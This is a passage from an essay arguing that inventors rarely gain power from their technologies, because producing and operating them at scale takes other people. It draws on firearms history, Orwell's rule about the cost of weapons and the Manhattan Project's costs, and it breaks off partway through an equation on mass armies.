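# Why Technology Can Concentrate Power: Inventing a Capability and Operating It at Scale

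## Inventing, producing and operating a technology

A new technology can change who holds power in a society by giving its holders a new capability, such as the ability to breach a wall or automate office work. Invention alone is rarely enough. After an inventor first makes the technology work, a producer has to make it in quantity, and an operator has to use it at scale, meaning in the quantity and for the time needed to change who prevails in a war, a market or a state. One party may fill all three roles, as when a company designs, builds and runs its own machines. Often, though, different parties fill them, and people other than the inventor gain the power.

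Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, notes that inventors in fiction often try to seize power by using what they have made, while real inventors sell it for money and status. Writers portray other makers more realistically. Fictional painters do not hoard their pictures so that they can use them to move people in person, and fictional chefs usually prefer to sell the food they cook rather than eat it all. Grace asks why inventors are portrayed differently, and how much this biases what people expect of future technologies, especially the risks.

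The claim about stories holds up in part. Grace's contrast fits one long-lived character, the lone scientist in a secret laboratory, better than it fits fiction as a whole. *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film* (Weingart, 2006) analysed 222 films about science from eight decades of cinema. A fifth of them portrayed science as a secret activity in a private basement, and the secret laboratory typically belonged to one scientist with at most one assistant. Weingart picked films largely by availability and students did most of the coding, so these shares describe only this sample. *Frankenstein 2.0* (Meyer, Cserer and Schmidt, 2013) examined 35 films about engineered life, most of them commercial successes, and counted eight independent bioengineers, eighteen employed ones, eleven research teams and nine companies. Eight of the eighteen employees pursued their own projects against their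 employers' wishes. Inventors who sell out also appear in films. Jan Domaradzki, who studied 145 films with geneticists in them, lists the capitalist who betrays science among the stock villains, alongside the "evil demiurge".

It is harder to say whether that character distorts real expectations, and Weingart concedes that researchers know almost nothing about how films affect opinions about science. There is still reason to worry, since most discussion of the more distant future takes place in science fiction, as the economist Robin Hanson observes in *The Economics of Science Fiction*. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore points out that the robot-apocalypse plot leaves out how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them.

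In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) offers a reason for the omission. He argues that futurists imagine small groups as far more self-sufficient than any modern group is. Human minds evolved in bands that made nearly everything they used, whereas a factory today buys parts from distant places, whose makers buy materials from other distant places. A plot in which one small group makes a discovery, keeps improving on it and takes over the world assumes that progress in the group's field depends on nothing outside that field and is enough on its own to win. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen a technology like that, and added that interdependence is too unromantic for most novels. His point about supply does not depend on the evolutionary explanation, which is conjecture, or on the essay's view of AI, which has aged badly. He suggested that software as a whole might far outstrip people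 long before any single program could pass for human in conversation.

### From knowledge to command

Between an idea and power over other people lie several steps, and each one calls for something that the previous one did not.

| Step | What it needs | Who may own or control it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Skill, time, earlier findings | Often no one for long, since people publish, talk and change employers |
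| A working example | A workshop, materials, money for failed attempts | The inventor, an employer or a patron |
| Production in quantity | Factories, raw materials, trained labour, capital | Manufacturers, investors, a state |
| Operation at scale | Users, training, fuel, food, repairs | Armies, companies, public agencies |
| Command over the operators | Pay, law, loyalty or fear | Rulers, officers, boards, owners |

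Each stage in the table generally costs more than the one before it and depends on the cooperation of more people. A rival can learn how a technology works at almost no cost, and the first holder can't take that knowledge back, whereas a rival who wants a second factory or a second army has to pay for one. Inventors are therefore in their strongest position at the invention stage, which is also the easiest for others to copy.

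Operation is the step that stories most often leave out. The sociologist G. William Domhoff notes in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that until quite recently an army could carry only enough food to march 50 to 60 miles. Beyond that it had to live off the countryside, whatever weapons it had. Railways also depended on more than their equipment. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) draws on the business historian Alfred Chandler, who showed that locomotives made fast transport possible in all weathers, but that regular and safe service took a large staff of managers to oversee track, stations, repairs and one another. The traditional family firm could not do this, and inventing a better locomotive would not have given anyone the organization to do it.

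Command over the operators is a separate problem, because soldiers and employees can refuse orders. Bar-Yam (2018), in *Power and leadership*, explains the different kinds of power by the motives that lead individuals to hand their decisions over to someone else. A commander whose soldiers no longer have those motives still has the equipment but cannot get them to operate it.

### Power to do things and power over people

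Political power here means the ability to make others comply. Wealth, fame and technical skill can help a person get it but do not guarantee it. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about how to define power more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sorts their definitions into power *to* do something and power *over* someone. Thomas Hobbes used the first sense when he defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin connects this sense to the French *pouvoir*, "to be able". Robert Dahl used the second, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Max Weber similarly defined power as an actor's chance of carrying out his own will despite resistance.

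Some theorists treat power over people as a kind of capacity, the capacity to impose one's will. Others, including Pitkin, regard capacity and power over people as different concepts. Whichever side is right, technology gives a practical reason to distinguish them. An invention increases its owner's capacity at once. For example, the owner of the first cannon can break a wall that nobody could break before. But to have power over the people behind the wall, the owner needs them to keep obeying, and that usually takes other people who will stay and enforce it.

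The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, defines power much as Dahl does and traces it to four sources. Ideological power comes from organisations that supply meaning, shared norms and ritual, such as churches. Economic power comes from organising the extraction, production and distribution of goods. Military power comes from organised violence. Political power, which Mann defines more narrowly than the general sense used above, comes from the state's regulation of a territory. Unlike most theorists, Mann treats the army as separate from the state, partly because armies have overthrown the governments that officially controlled them. Hall and Schroeder, in *An Anatomy of Power*, single out this separation as the most distinctive part of his model. As Domhoff stresses, holders of one kind of power can convert it into another, for example by using money to hire soldiers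 or soldiers to seize a treasury.

Mann leaves science out of his four sources of social power because, he argues, it has very little distributive power, the power some people exercise over others. Science has enormously increased collective power, which people gain by cooperating. But scientists work in rather small elite professions that can hardly mobilise a social movement, and they build great techniques of power "usually in the service of others". Mann's example is nuclear power, where those who held economic, political and military power subordinated the science to their own purposes. Ralph Schroeder, whom Mann is answering, rates science higher, as a third autonomous structure of modern society beside the market and the state.

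Mann's account provides much of the answer to Grace. In practice, inventors sell their technology because they lack the organisation needed to make people obey them with it, and the buyers have that organisation. But the account covers scientists as a profession, and an inventor who also owns a large company already holds one of Mann's four sources of power.

### One weapon a month

In a hypothetical case, an inventor working alone builds one superior weapon a month. Anyone who carries one fights as well as five soldiers with ordinary arms, and a force's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Each weapon sells for 10 coins and uses 4 coins' worth of materials. A soldier earns 2 coins a month. The local ruler employs 1,000 soldiers and can afford 1,000 of the new weapons.

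Suppose the inventor wants to take over. She can earn money from her weapons only by selling them, which arms other people. If she keeps them all and finds an unpaid volunteer for each, after a year she has 12 fighters who are together worth 60 ordinary soldiers, against 1,000. To match them she needs 200 weapons, which take her 200 months, or nearly 17 years, to make. If she sells every weapon, she makes a profit of 6 coins a month, which is enough to hire three soldiers if she spends none of it on living expenses.

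The inventor's workshop makes one weapon a month, so it would need 83 years to arm the ruler's 1,000 soldiers. The ruler instead buys one weapon and gives it to 100 gunsmiths as a pattern, and they make the full thousand in ten months. His army now counts for 5,000. If the inventor has made ten more weapons in that time and armed ten volunteers, her side counts for 50. The ratio is still one to a hundred, as it was when ten people would have faced a thousand with the old arms. Once both sides have the weapon, its superiority cancels out, and their relative strength depends on how many people each can put in the field. The inventor gets the price of one weapon and perhaps a reputation, while the ruler gains an advantage over any neighbour who still has 1,000 soldiers with the old arms.

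The costs support the same conclusion. The ruler pays 10,000 coins once for the thousand weapons, at 10 coins each. He pays the soldiers 2,000 coins every month for as long as he employs them, so their total pay matches the cost of the weapons after five months and exceeds it after that.

These results depend much more on some assumptions than on others. Secrecy, for example, gives the inventor more time, but that helps only if she can do enough with it. If the ruler never gets a pattern to copy, she only ever faces 1,000 ordinary soldiers, and the number of months she needs is 1,000 divided by the number of soldiers each weapon is worth. If each weapon is worth five soldiers, she needs 200 months, and by the end 200 people have had to keep the secret. If each is worth 100, she needs ten months, and only ten people have had to keep it.

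If the weapon is worth more than 1,000 soldiers, one person can use it decisively. The inventor then has no operators to pay, train or keep loyal. Stories about inventors who seize power usually assume something like this. To govern after defeating an army, the inventor would still need people to collect taxes and settle disputes, although a threat that nobody can counter might persuade the existing officials to keep working.

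An inventor can also gain power, less obviously, if only she can renew a supply the weapon needs. Suppose it fires only with a powder that spoils within a month, and she alone knows how to make it and can make enough for the whole army. If she stops, the ruler's strength falls from 5,000 back to 1,000. He can still send a few of the thousand to arrest her, but if a hostile neighbour has 3,000 ordinary soldiers on the border, he cannot risk a month without powder. She can then ask for money, a post at court, or a say in how he uses the army. How much she gets depends on his enemies, the size of his stockpile and how soon someone else works out the recipe. The argument that AI will break the older pattern amounts to a claim that AI developers meet one or more of these conditions.

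### Whether technologies favour particular rulers

The weapon in the hypothetical case is neutral because it serves whoever can pay for large numbers of it. Winner argues that some technologies are less neutral and favour particular arrangements of power and authority. In the strong version of his claim, a technology *requires* certain social conditions to work at all. His clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that it needs a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command. In the weaker version, a technology is only *strongly compatible* with certain relationships. For instance, advocates of solar energy held that it suits a democratic society because local communities can run it themselves, but they did not say that it makes democracy necessary.

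The opposing view is that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology. Winner accepts this as a corrective to the idea that machines shape society by themselves, but objects that, taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all. Yet his own best example leaves much for institutions to decide. The bomb requires hierarchy inside the organisation that handles it, and Winner says this holds whatever the regime outside. Democracies and dictatorships can therefore both keep bombs, and who commands the hierarchy remains a political question.

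The two views come closest on cost. George Orwell based a rule about tyranny on the price of weapons, and Winner gives a peaceful example. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s onwards. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the case, concluded that the developers did not intend to concentrate the industry, but the gains went mainly to the very large growers. A defender of the institutional view can reply, as Winner himself acknowledges, that public agricultural research had favoured big farms for decades, so a machine for big farms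 was the likely result. He also thinks that people have by far the most freedom to choose a technology's form when they first introduce it, before investment and habit fix the design. At that stage, inventors and their funders can still influence who will be able to use it.

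## Gunmakers, soldiers and rulers

The history of firearms provides more than five centuries of evidence on whether weapon makers gain power from their weapons. The best-known early maker is Orbán (also spelled Urban), a cannon founder who offered his skill to both sides before the Ottoman siege of Constantinople in 1453.

### Orbán's cannon

In the usual version of the story, Orbán offered his services to the last Byzantine emperor, Constantine XI, in 1452. The emperor could not afford him, so Orbán went to the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II. But the fifteenth-century Greek historian Doukas, in *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks* (1975 translation), writes that the cannon founder, whom he describes only as a very competent Hungarian, had come to Constantinople long before. The emperor granted him a small stipend and then failed to pay even that. Desperate, the founder left for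 Mehmed, who fed, clothed and paid him generously. Doukas thought a quarter of that pay would have kept him in the city.

Constantine had very little money to pay anyone. *Constantine XI Dragaš Palaeologus (1404–1453)* (Philippides, 2018) describes an empty treasury, which the court probably hoped to refill by putting pressure on Mehmed over an Ottoman pretender living in Constantinople. Mehmed instead cut off the 300,000 aspers a year he had been sending for the pretender's upkeep. According to a contemporary account that Philippides cites, the emperor melted down church vessels for coin because soldiers and labourers would not work without wages.

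Mehmed asked the founder whether he could cast a gun that would break the city's walls. The founder said he could, and that he knew the walls precisely, but that he could not guarantee to fire it. The sultan told him to cast it and leave the firing to him. The casting took three months. In January 1453 Mehmed tested the gun outside his palace at Adrianople, now Edirne, after warning the townspeople about the noise, and the stone flew a mile. Sixty oxen then dragged the gun towards Constantinople, about 150 miles away. The journey took all of February and March, at roughly two and a half miles a day.

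In *The Siege of Constantinople, 1453*, Kritovoulos, a Greek who served Mehmed as an official, gives the other main account of how the gun was made. He writes of several cannon-makers who already had guns and asked for the money to build one more, and he does not single out any Hungarian. From the two accounts, we can roughly separate what each side contributed.

| Stage | The founder | The sultan |
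|---|---|---|
| Casting | Design, mould, knowledge of the walls | Pay, a reported 1,500 talents of bronze and tin, fuel for three days of continuous melting |
| Transport | No recorded part | 30 wagons, 60 oxen, 400 men to steady the gun, 250 carpenters and assistants to bridge rough ground |
| Bombardment | Finding the range, oiling the hot barrel so that it would not crack | Powder and shot, guards, the choice of which walls to attack |
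| Assault | None | Infantry, cavalry, a fleet and reserves |

Even some of the work credited to the founder depended on other people. Doukas reports that a Hungarian envoy in the camp taught the founder to place three shots in a triangle instead of hitting the same spot twice. The oil came at least partly from Genoese merchants in Galata, across the harbour, some of whom supplied the sultan's camp and then slipped away to fight for the defenders.

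Historians generally accept that a founder of this name cast a great bombard for Mehmed, but they are less sure of the details. The University of Oxford's *Fall of Constantinople, 1453* credits him with the largest of about seventy guns only "according to the traditional account", and Ottoman founders cast most of the others. Doukas writes that the gun survived the siege and stayed in the sultan's service, which contradicts a popular story that it burst and killed its maker. Doukas's account is not fully consistent, since the founder could not promise to fire the gun but later aims it with skill.

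It is also doubtful that the gun won the siege. In a detailed study reviewed by the Byzantine historian Michael Angold (2011), Marios Philippides and Walter Hanak conclude that the artillery did relatively little and that its effect was largely psychological. The defenders withstood the bombardment, the mining of the walls and the first two waves of the final assault. The third wave, by the sultan's elite Janissary infantry, broke through after the Genoese commander Giustiniani left the field mortally wounded. The historian Kelly DeVries thinks the artillery mattered more, but that mortars near the harbour did the damage by stretching the garrison to breaking point. Kritovoulos credits Mehmed himself with designing those mortars. "Largely psychological" is probably too strong, because both chroniclers describe collapsed sections of wall and place the main assault there.

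During the siege Mehmed moved his founder to the harbour side. Philippides and Hanak read this as a demotion, while Angold thinks it more likely that Mehmed wanted him to supervise the mortars. In either case, the sultan decided where the founder worked. The founder had the most bargaining power earlier, when two rulers could still compete for him.

Constantine might not have gained much by outbidding Mehmed. The defenders already had cannon, smaller than the sultan's, and the recoil tended to damage the walls they stood on. A gun that took sixty oxen to move was far more useful to a ruler with a field army than to one besieged behind old walls, and few rulers of the period could have used it well. Agoston (2013) points out in *War-Winning Weapons* that most states had limited capacity to make large bombards, struggled to haul them, and ran short of gunners, shot and powder. Castles more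 often surrendered because they lacked food, defenders or hope of relief. Even Mehmed failed to capture Belgrade in 1456, though he brought heavy guns.

### Copying and control in Japan

The traditional account of how firearms reached Japan comes from the *Teppōki*, an early seventeenth-century chronicle. In 1543 a ship with Portuguese aboard landed at Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. *Europeans Begin Trade with Japan* (McCaskey, 2022) reports that the local lord bought their guns and had working copies made. Samurai Archives, a reference site that follows the chronicle, reports dozens of guns within little more than a year. A merchant from the port of Sakai stayed on the island for a year or two, learned the craft and took it home. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, adds that smiths improved the design and were soon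 making guns by the thousands.

Specialists distrust much of this. Thomas Conlan (2003), in *Review of Tanegashima*, notes that a Confucian scholar wrote the chronicle sixty-three years after the event, and that it glorifies the island's ruling family. Firearms had also reached the region earlier. In 1466 an official from the Ryukyu kingdom, in what is now Okinawa, startled bystanders in Kyoto by setting one off, and archaeologists have found bullets in an Okinawan fort that fell in 1458. The Nippon Foundation explains that scholars still disagree about whether the people who brought the 1543 guns were Portuguese, Chinese or Japanese pirates, and about where the guns were made. Japanese smiths undoubtedly copied the guns, however, and built an industry around them. None of the smiths could have named the weapon's inventor, who got nothing from that industry.

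If the chronicle is broadly right, the lord of Tanegashima had a head start over every other warlord in Japan, but he did not keep it for long. Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, who had far more land and soldiers, unified the country over the following decades, and all three used guns.

Historians disagree about how much the guns contributed. In the famous version of the battle of Nagashino in 1575, Nobunaga's gunners shot down the charging cavalry of the rival Takeda clan. Conlan notes recent scepticism about the sources for this story. *Japanese matchlock myths debunked* (2021), from the history blog Rekishi Nihon, goes further and argues that the Takeda attacked on foot, that spearmen stopped them and that gunners played a very small role. That may understate the role of guns. Conlan knows of at least twenty-five documents that describe gunshot wounds between 1563 and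 1600, so soldiers certainly fought with guns. But he thinks their effect on tactics and organisation needs more research. On that evidence, McCaskey's claim that firearms made traditional samurai warfare obsolete is too strong.

The Negoro temple was the closest Japan came to a gunmaker with an army. It was one of the main centres of gun production, along with Sakai and the town of Kunitomo. Its warrior monks both made guns and fielded gunners, which for a time made the temple a considerable local power. Hideyoshi burned it in 1585. By then he had a much larger army and could get guns from many other workshops.

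Ieyasu founded the Tokugawa government, which ruled from 1603 to 1868. The popular account of its gun policy comes from Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, whose *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two centuries after 1637. Perrin wrote that Ieyasu drew the leading Kunitomo smiths into government service and required official approval for their orders. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* also describes the government collecting guns and taking control of gunmakers, and suggests it did so because an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai who had practised with the sword since childhood.

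Japanese historians accept much less of Perrin's thesis that Japan abandoned guns than English-language readers usually do. Enomoto reports that they dismiss it as contrary to the archives, because both warriors and peasants kept guns. Villagers used them to scare off or kill animals that damaged crops, and for most of the period people thought of these guns as farm tools. The government did restrict firearms, but the evidence fits control better than abandonment. According to Samurai Archives, the government gathered information on how many guns were in circulation and confiscated many of them. Conlan describes a Tokugawa monopoly that took shape during the seventeenth century.

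Peace also weakened the smiths. During the civil wars, a smith whose lord paid badly could look for another, much as Orbán had done. Once one government had defeated or subdued all the others, the market shrank, and that government was both the smiths' most important customer and the one making the rules. The smiths still had their skills but could no longer take them elsewhere.

### Gatling, Maxim and Kalashnikov

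Unlike most early gunsmiths, later designers had patents, companies and fame. Richard Gatling, an American, patented his hand-cranked machine gun in 1862 and made money from it. He later wrote that he had hoped the gun would let one man do the fighting of a hundred, making large armies unnecessary and so saving soldiers from battle and disease. Governments bought the gun but went on to build even larger armies.

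Hiram Maxim, an American working in London, built the first fully automatic machine gun in the 1880s. The British arms firm Vickers bought his company in 1897, and he was knighted in 1901. In colonial wars, guns like his let small European forces defeat much larger ones. Hilaire Belloc satirised this advantage in the couplet "we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not". The "we" are the colonisers, who owed Maxim nothing more once they had paid for the guns. By the First World War, both the British and German armies were using machine guns derived from his design.

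Mikhail Kalashnikov worked under a different economic system. Victor Davis Hanson, reviewing three books about the AK-47 rifle in The New Atlantis (2011), writes that Kalashnikov was mostly responsible for the design, but a team of Soviet engineers helped him and he drew on earlier German and Russian prototypes. Kalashnikov rose to lieutenant general and received his country's highest honours, but made no Western-style profit from some 100 million rifles, including variants. In his memoir he seems almost wistful about the millions of dollars that Eugene Stoner, who designed the American M16, earned from that rifle. Stoner never received comparable public acclaim. Property law made a large difference to what the two men earned, but it gave neither of them command over soldiers.

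Kalashnikov said he had designed the rifle to protect his homeland from another invasion. The Soviet government shipped it to revolutionaries abroad, and allied states manufactured it more cheaply. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its former republics and clients sold off their stockpiles. The United States eventually became the largest buyer, because American weapons would have revealed who was arming its poorer allies. Some of the rifles reached terrorists who were enemies of Russia, which Kalashnikov at times regretted. At a ceremony for the weapon's sixtieth anniversary, he said that he slept well and blamed politicians for the violence. This defence is incomplete, but it describes his position accurately. The state owned his design, and he had no say over its exports, just as he had no say when the state exiled his family under Stalin.

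### Krupp and Zaharoff

Some arms makers gained political influence, and the Krupp family of Essen is probably the best example. Friedrich Krupp founded the firm in 1811 to make the kind of cast steel that English manufacturers already produced. His son Alfred began making steel guns in the 1840s. The Prussian army tested one in 1849 but bought none until 1859, when it ordered about 300 barrels. By the time Alfred died in 1887, the firm employed about 20,000 people in Essen and sold guns to governments across Europe and beyond. His successor helped finance the Navy League, which campaigned for a battle fleet that would need Krupp's armour plate. In 1913 the socialist deputy Karl Liebknecht revealed that the firm's Berlin office had been bribing officials for confidential information.

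Alfred Krupp was a capable inventor, so his case does not cleanly separate invention from production. But the timing suggests that production mattered more to his influence. In 1849 he had a working steel gun but almost no influence. He gained it later, when his firm had an enormous plant that the state could not quickly replace, foreign customers who gave the firm other options, and an office in the capital.

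Eighteenth-century Britain also depended on its gunmakers, but none of them became as powerful as Krupp. Satia's *Empire of Guns* describes Samuel Galton, a Birmingham gunmaker whose fellow Quakers condemned his trade. Galton replied that the state relied on industry for all its war needs and that every industrial job in Birmingham contributed to war in some way, so he was no worse than the copper supplier or the taxpayer, as Satia recounts in Stanford News' *Great Britain's need for guns, war supplies drove 18th-century industrialism*. His moral defence also suggests why no single gunmaker could dictate to the government, since the work was spread over thousands of people in many trades. The military, in turn, funded gunmakers' new methods and protected their devices from workers who wanted to destroy labour-saving machines, according to The New Republic's *A System in Denial*, a review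 of Satia's book.

Basil Zaharoff is an even clearer case, because he invented nothing. He sold weapons for the Swedish industrialist Thorsten Nordenfelt, then for Maxim and finally for Vickers. He sold Greece one of Nordenfelt's steam submarines and then helped to sell two to its rival, the Ottoman Empire. In 1888 Nordenfelt agreed not to compete with Maxim's firm for twenty-five years, and the House of Lords held him to it, which shut him out of the trade. Zaharoff continued to rise in it, and during the First World War the British government used him in secret, unsuccessful attempts to bribe Ottoman leaders into making peace.

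Zaharoff's access to governments is documented, but much of what popular writers between the wars said about him starting wars for profit is legend. He knew ministers in several countries, had large sums at his disposal and could carry messages that officials preferred not to carry themselves. Governments could stop using him whenever they liked. Even Krupp's position depended on who governed Germany. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg sentenced Alfried Krupp, Alfred's great-grandson, to twelve years in prison and the loss of his property. In 1951 the American high commissioner released him and gave the property back.

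### The gunmaker and the gunman

A gunmaker with a thousand pistols can rob a shop, as a gunman with one pistol can, but he can't rob a thousand shops alone because he can fire only one or two pistols at a time. To use the rest, he has to give them to other people, who can then ignore him, sell the pistols or point them at him. A ruler usually has paymasters, officers and courts to manage that danger. Differences in this kind of organisation also help explain why some states get more out of a new weapon than others. Price is a separate factor. Orwell contrasted weapons that only states can afford with the muskets and rifles that ordinary people can own.

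We cannot tell from famous cases how often gunmakers gain power. Chroniclers wrote about Orbán because Constantinople fell, and they had little reason to record gunmakers who worked for the losing side or whose guns failed. Some successes may be hidden too, because if a gunsmith seized territory with his own weapons, later historians would probably classify him as a ruler. If Kritovoulos is right about the mortars, Mehmed designed weapons himself, yet hardly anyone thinks of him as an inventor.

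Firearms also give their makers unusually little lasting control. A maker can refuse to sell more guns, or withhold spare parts and ammunition, but a gun that has already left the workshop works for whoever holds it. Kalashnikov's rifles could therefore end up with Russia's enemies, and Maxim's design could serve both sides of a war. By contrast, a company that keeps a technology on its own machines and sells only access to it can still cut a customer off after the sale.

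## The cost of making a weapon and who can hold it

Anyone holding a gun can use it, but someone must first be able to afford to make it. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell based a general rule about political power on the cost of making weapons. The British weekly Tribune published the essay on 19 October 1945, about ten weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Orwell complained that the newspapers had published plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly discussed how difficult the bomb was to manufacture.

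Orwell expected the atomic bomb to reinforce a concentration of power that had been going on for years. President Truman's remarks about which secrets to keep from the Soviet Union implied that the bomb was extremely expensive and took an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. While the bomb was only a rumour, Orwell wrote, many people had believed that splitting the atom was a problem for physicists alone, and that once they solved it almost anybody could have the weapon, even a madman working alone. If that had been true, small states would have become the equals of great ones, and individuals would have had far more power against the state.

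George Orwell argued that periods when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be periods of despotism, whereas when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. The flintlock musket was fairly effective and could be made almost anywhere, which in his view made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle, loaded from the rear instead of down the barrel, was more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans, Ethiopians and Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After that, he thought, every advance helped the state against the individual and industrial countries against the rest. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939,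 and only three could by 1945.

Orwell expected exceptions to his rule, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as the strong cannot counter it. The rule also combines two relationships that can change separately, the one between strong and weak states and the one between rulers and their subjects. The atomic bomb is a good test of the rule between states but a poor one between rulers and subjects, because a government can hardly use it against a crowd at home.

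### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The United States built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, an army programme that began in 1942. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson broke down its costs in the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the work. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reproduces their figures.

| Spending to the end of 1945 | Million dollars | Share |
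|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly enriching uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (designing the bomb) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford made the fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that explode in a bomb, and accounted for 84 per cent of the money. Adding special materials and heavy water brings production to about 90 per cent. Los Alamos and the other research together accounted for 8 per cent. The Oak Ridge total includes $27 million for a laboratory, but counting that as research would change the shares by little more than one percentage point. The figures leave out a separate air force project that modified 46 bombers and trained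 the crews.

A single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, cost $512 million, almost seven times as much as Los Alamos. The army also built two plants that enriched uranium by other methods and the plutonium works at Hanford, because nobody was sure which approach would work. In late 1942 the bomb existed only on paper. Twenty-two months later the project had 125,310 active employees, according to a once-secret personnel report that the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2013) examines. The construction camp at Hanford alone housed 50,000 people at its peak, by the Department of Energy's count.

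These figures support Orwell's view that physics was the smaller part of the problem. The physicists could not build a bomb without the plants, and they could advise on its use but not decide it.

Whether the bomb was "fantastically expensive", as Orwell put it, depends on who was paying. Brookings puts the project at about $20 billion in 1996 prices up to August 1945, which was about 0.6 per cent of the roughly $3.3 trillion the United States spent on the war. In the same prices, the country spent more on small arms, the kind of weapon Orwell called democratic, than on the bomb. Small arms took $24 billion, not counting ammunition, and tanks took $64 billion.

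Rifles and atomic bombs differ in when the buyer has to pay. Rebels can start with a few rifles and get more later, whereas nearly all the spending on the atomic bomb came before the first one was ready. The Manhattan Project had made four devices by August 1945, at an average of $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but a fifth would have cost far less because the plants were already running. The upfront cost shuts out anyone who cannot pay it, but a state that can pay it can then make more bombs fairly cheaply.

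The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo probably came closer than any other private group to the madman in the rumour, but it was far from a lone inventor. It had an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion in 1995. It recruited scientists and engineers and built its own production plant. It made a chemical weapon in small amounts and used it to kill at least seven people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least twelve on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where it also injured thousands. It never managed to produce the weapon on the large scale it had planned. It also failed to make a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties, although *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes its resources as impressive and its staff as dedicated. Within weeks of the subway attack, police had arrested more than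 200 of its key members.

### States with the bomb and states without it

Orwell reported that the Soviet Union was generally expected to have the bomb within a few years, and it tested one on 29 August 1949. The device closely followed an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. The stolen information saved Soviet scientists time, but their government still had to build its own reactors and processing plants, partly with prison labour. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

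Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia owned almost 86 per cent of them. China had about 620, up from 600 a year earlier. Orwell's three or four countries have become nine, but the distribution of warheads still looks much like the world he described, with two states far ahead of the rest.

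Cost does not explain which nine states have nuclear weapons. China, Pakistan and North Korea were poor when they first tested a bomb, while many richer countries have none. Canada took part in the wartime bomb project, and a Canadian company helped build the project's heavy water plants, but Canada never made a bomb of its own. West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry by the 1960s but did not build one. Sweden abandoned its weapons programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb during the 1970s, which gives some idea of how many could have tried. There is no exact count of the states that could have built a bomb but didn't, because almost any industrial country could build one if it had enough time and was willing to spend enough.

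Those countries had several reasons to abstain. Some had an ally that promised to protect them, most signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and in several the public or the army had doubts. The high cost keeps out private groups and the poorest states. It matters much less for industrial countries, particularly because nuclear weapons demand a lot of money but relatively little reorganisation, according to the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Policies can also change. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at SIPRI, told the German broadcaster DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO.

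Orwell also expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them, tacitly agree not to use the bomb on one another, and use it or threaten to use it only against people who could not retaliate. He thought this would leave subject peoples with even less hope. The nuclear powers have avoided using the bomb on one another, and his phrase "cold war" became the name for the period that followed. But he was wrong about the subject peoples. Most European colonies became independent within thirty years of the essay, and the bomb did not help their rulers keep them. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and gave up Algeria in 1962. The United States later withdrew from Vietnam, and the Soviet Union from Afghanistan, without defeating opponents who had no nuclear weapons.

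More recent wars fit the same pattern, at least so far. Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) lists three conflicts in which a nuclear state faces opponents without the bomb: Russia against Ukraine, the United States against Iran, and Israel against Palestine and Lebanon. Kristensen and Korda note that Russia has fired the nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads. By June 2026 Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years. The bomb probably deters other states from invading its owner, but it has been much less useful for making a weaker opponent obey.

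### Mass armies and railways

The other half of Orwell's rule concerns rulers and their subjects. Cheap weapons might help ordinary people by making rulers need more of these people as soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) investigated what determines how many soldiers rulers need. They collected figures on army size, the share of the population under arms and recruitment methods for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their main tests used only years in which a country was at war, which gave them 443 observations.

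First they looked for sudden changes at three dates. Their equation for army size was, in effect:

army size = the country's own baseline + *a* (from 1789) + *b* (from 1859) + *c* (from 1970)

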